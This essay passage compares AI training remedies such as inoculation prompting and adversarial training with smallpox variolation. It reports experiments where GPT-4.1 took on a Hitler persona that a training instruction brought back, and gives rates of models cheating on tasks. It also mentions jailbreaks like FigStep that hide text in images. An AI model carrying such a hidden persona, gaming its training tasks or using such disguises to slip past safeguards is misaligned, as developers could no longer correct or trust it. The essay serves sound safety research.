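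The bad behaviour can also remain in the model, more like a herpes virus, which stays in the body, than like smallpox. In the experiment with ten versions of GPT-4.1, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in the format used for those answers. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during training, seven of the ten did so no more than 1% of the time once it was removed. But when the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was almost 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back.

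Results closer to commercial training are mixed. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the method reduced broader misbehaviour by 75–90% in the company's own reinforcement learning, and report that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The method may work better there because the model learns from its own answers and reasoning. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment fell from 21.6% to 11.6% in tests that repeated the training instruction exactly. Against cheating itself, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection as only partial. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports cheating rates of 23% to 45% with the method, depending on the test prompt, while a model trained without a remedy cheated 49.8% of the time under its training prompt.

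Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, improved the method by adding the instruction only to the flawed examples. They paired a small set of clean examples with varied ordinary prompts and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training. Across six combinations of models and habits, the bad habit appeared less often when nobody asked for it, and the models kept more of the useful skill. Mistaking flawed examples for clean ones did much more harm than the opposite error, so a developer should leave doubtful examples out of the clean set. The models would still show the bad habit when someone asked for it directly.

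### What the comparison gets right

Smallpox researchers also had to use imperfect comparisons. They could not study the early stages of the disease in people, so they infected mice with mousepox. *The Pathogenesis, Pathology and Immunology of Smallpox and Vaccinia* warns that "mice are not men and mousepox is not smallpox". Mousepox helped explain how such a virus moves through the body before symptoms appear, but it was misleading about which organs smallpox affected, because it attacks the liver and spleen far more than smallpox did.

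The comparison between variolation and adversarial training correctly suggests that protection depends on how closely a new threat resembles the old one. Cowpox protected against smallpox because their antigens were similar, and training on MM-SafetyBench stopped FigStep because both hide text in pictures. But resemblance is harder to judge between attacks than between viruses, since training on FigStep gave poor results against MM-SafetyBench.

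Partial protection can also reduce harm even when it fails to prevent an attack. Vaccinated people who caught smallpox were less likely to die, and some disguises that get requests past Anthropic's safeguards make the model much worse at answering scientific questions.

Jenner tended to blame failures on "spurious" cowpox, and a developer who treats every new jailbreak as an isolated fault could make the same mistake. Developers should check whether similar attacks also work before deciding that the problem is narrow.
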